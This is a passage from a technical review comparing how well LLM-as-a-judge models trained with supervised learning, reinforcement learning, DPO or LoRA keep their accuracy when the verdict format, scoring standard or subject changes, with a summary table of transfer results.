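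Gains from training with one judge can also carry over to other judges. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) reports training models to assess their own replies using only 160 prompts, with GPT-5.4 supplying the reward. The improvement held when two other judges did the scoring. This gives the format explanation some support, although the three judges may share preferences that people don't.

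### Why the results conflict

Whether trained judging carries over seems to depend most on the kind of change the model faces. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to give yes/no verdicts on single images, then having it choose between two images. Both tasks included judging safety, so the subject stayed the same while the form of the verdict changed. Supervised training raised the score on single images from 72.8 to 89.5 but lowered it on pairs from 73.1 to 49.4. A judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 85.2 on single images and 82.2 on pairs.

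A change of standard can do similar damage. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, on GPT-generated scores and explanations. They tested the models on similar data and on FLASK, a set of answers scored by people. On FLASK, the smaller model improved and the larger one got worse. The larger model gave the top score more often as training went on. Its correlation with human scores rose slightly for conciseness and readability but fell for logical correctness and factuality. This is what one would expect if the model had come to rely more on surface features.

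| Study and judge | What changed | Gain on familiar material | Gain on new material | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, SFT and DPO | Answers from newer models | 27.1 points | 26.3 points | 0.97 |
| Singh and colleagues, SFT and DPO | Unseen questions | 39.7 points | 32.1 points | 0.81 |
| Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | One image to two | 12.4 points | 9.2 points | 0.74 |
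| Wu and colleagues, supervised | One image to two | 16.7 points | −23.7 points | −1.42 |
| Zubiaga and colleagues, 8B, English | GPT's scores to human scores | 0.315 (correlation) | 0.092 (correlation) | 0.29 |
| Zubiaga and colleagues, 70B, English | GPT's scores to human scores | 0.097 (correlation) | −0.154 (correlation) | −1.59 |

A change of subject falls between these extremes, and the size of the change may matter little. A verifier described in *SIFT* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of reasoning it was trained on and about 0.63 elsewhere, so it kept roughly half of its advantage over chance. Transfer between school and competition mathematics gave 0.62 to 0.63, barely above the 0.60 to 0.61 for transfer between school mathematics and commonsense questions.

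Varied training data probably helps, but the kind of variety matters. Kapoor and colleagues drew on many datasets, and Xiao and colleagues used answers from several models. Wu and colleagues trained their supervised judge on six datasets, but all six involved judging one image at a time. Of Huang and colleagues' four judges, Auto-J transferred best. It had been trained in both comparing and scoring, but it was also nearly twice the size of JudgeLM and PandaLM. The format explanation fits this pattern, because training on one kind of verdict need not teach a model to give another. It less easily explains why training sometimes worsened verdicts the untrained model could already give.

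The type of label explains less. Correctness means much the same in every dataset, while a score of 4 out of 5 depends on who is scoring, so correctness labels should transfer better. The results of Singh and colleagues and of Zubiaga and colleagues fit this. But *SIFT*'s verifier also judged reasoning and lost half of its advantage, while a preference judge did well in *Lost in Translation* (2026). That paper trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images, on verdicts alone from one benchmark, and the model's score on another benchmark of the same kind rose by 14%.

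That result is also evidence against blaming supervised training itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which isn't about judges, argues that supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if the data are suitable. Wu and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because their reinforcement-trained judge reasoned in writing before its verdict. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge answers to biomedical tasks. Reinforcement learning alone lowered its accuracy by 6 points even on the kinds of task it had practised, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result, 81%.

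LoRA might protect a judge's existing abilities by limiting how much training can change the model, but the evidence is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used LoRA and found good transfer, while de Oliveira and colleagues used it in the run that made their judge worse. Zubiaga and colleagues trained all the weights, which damaged their larger model but improved their smaller one on FLASK. These studies also differ in their labels, data and tests, and none of them trained the same judge with LoRA and with full training on the same examples.
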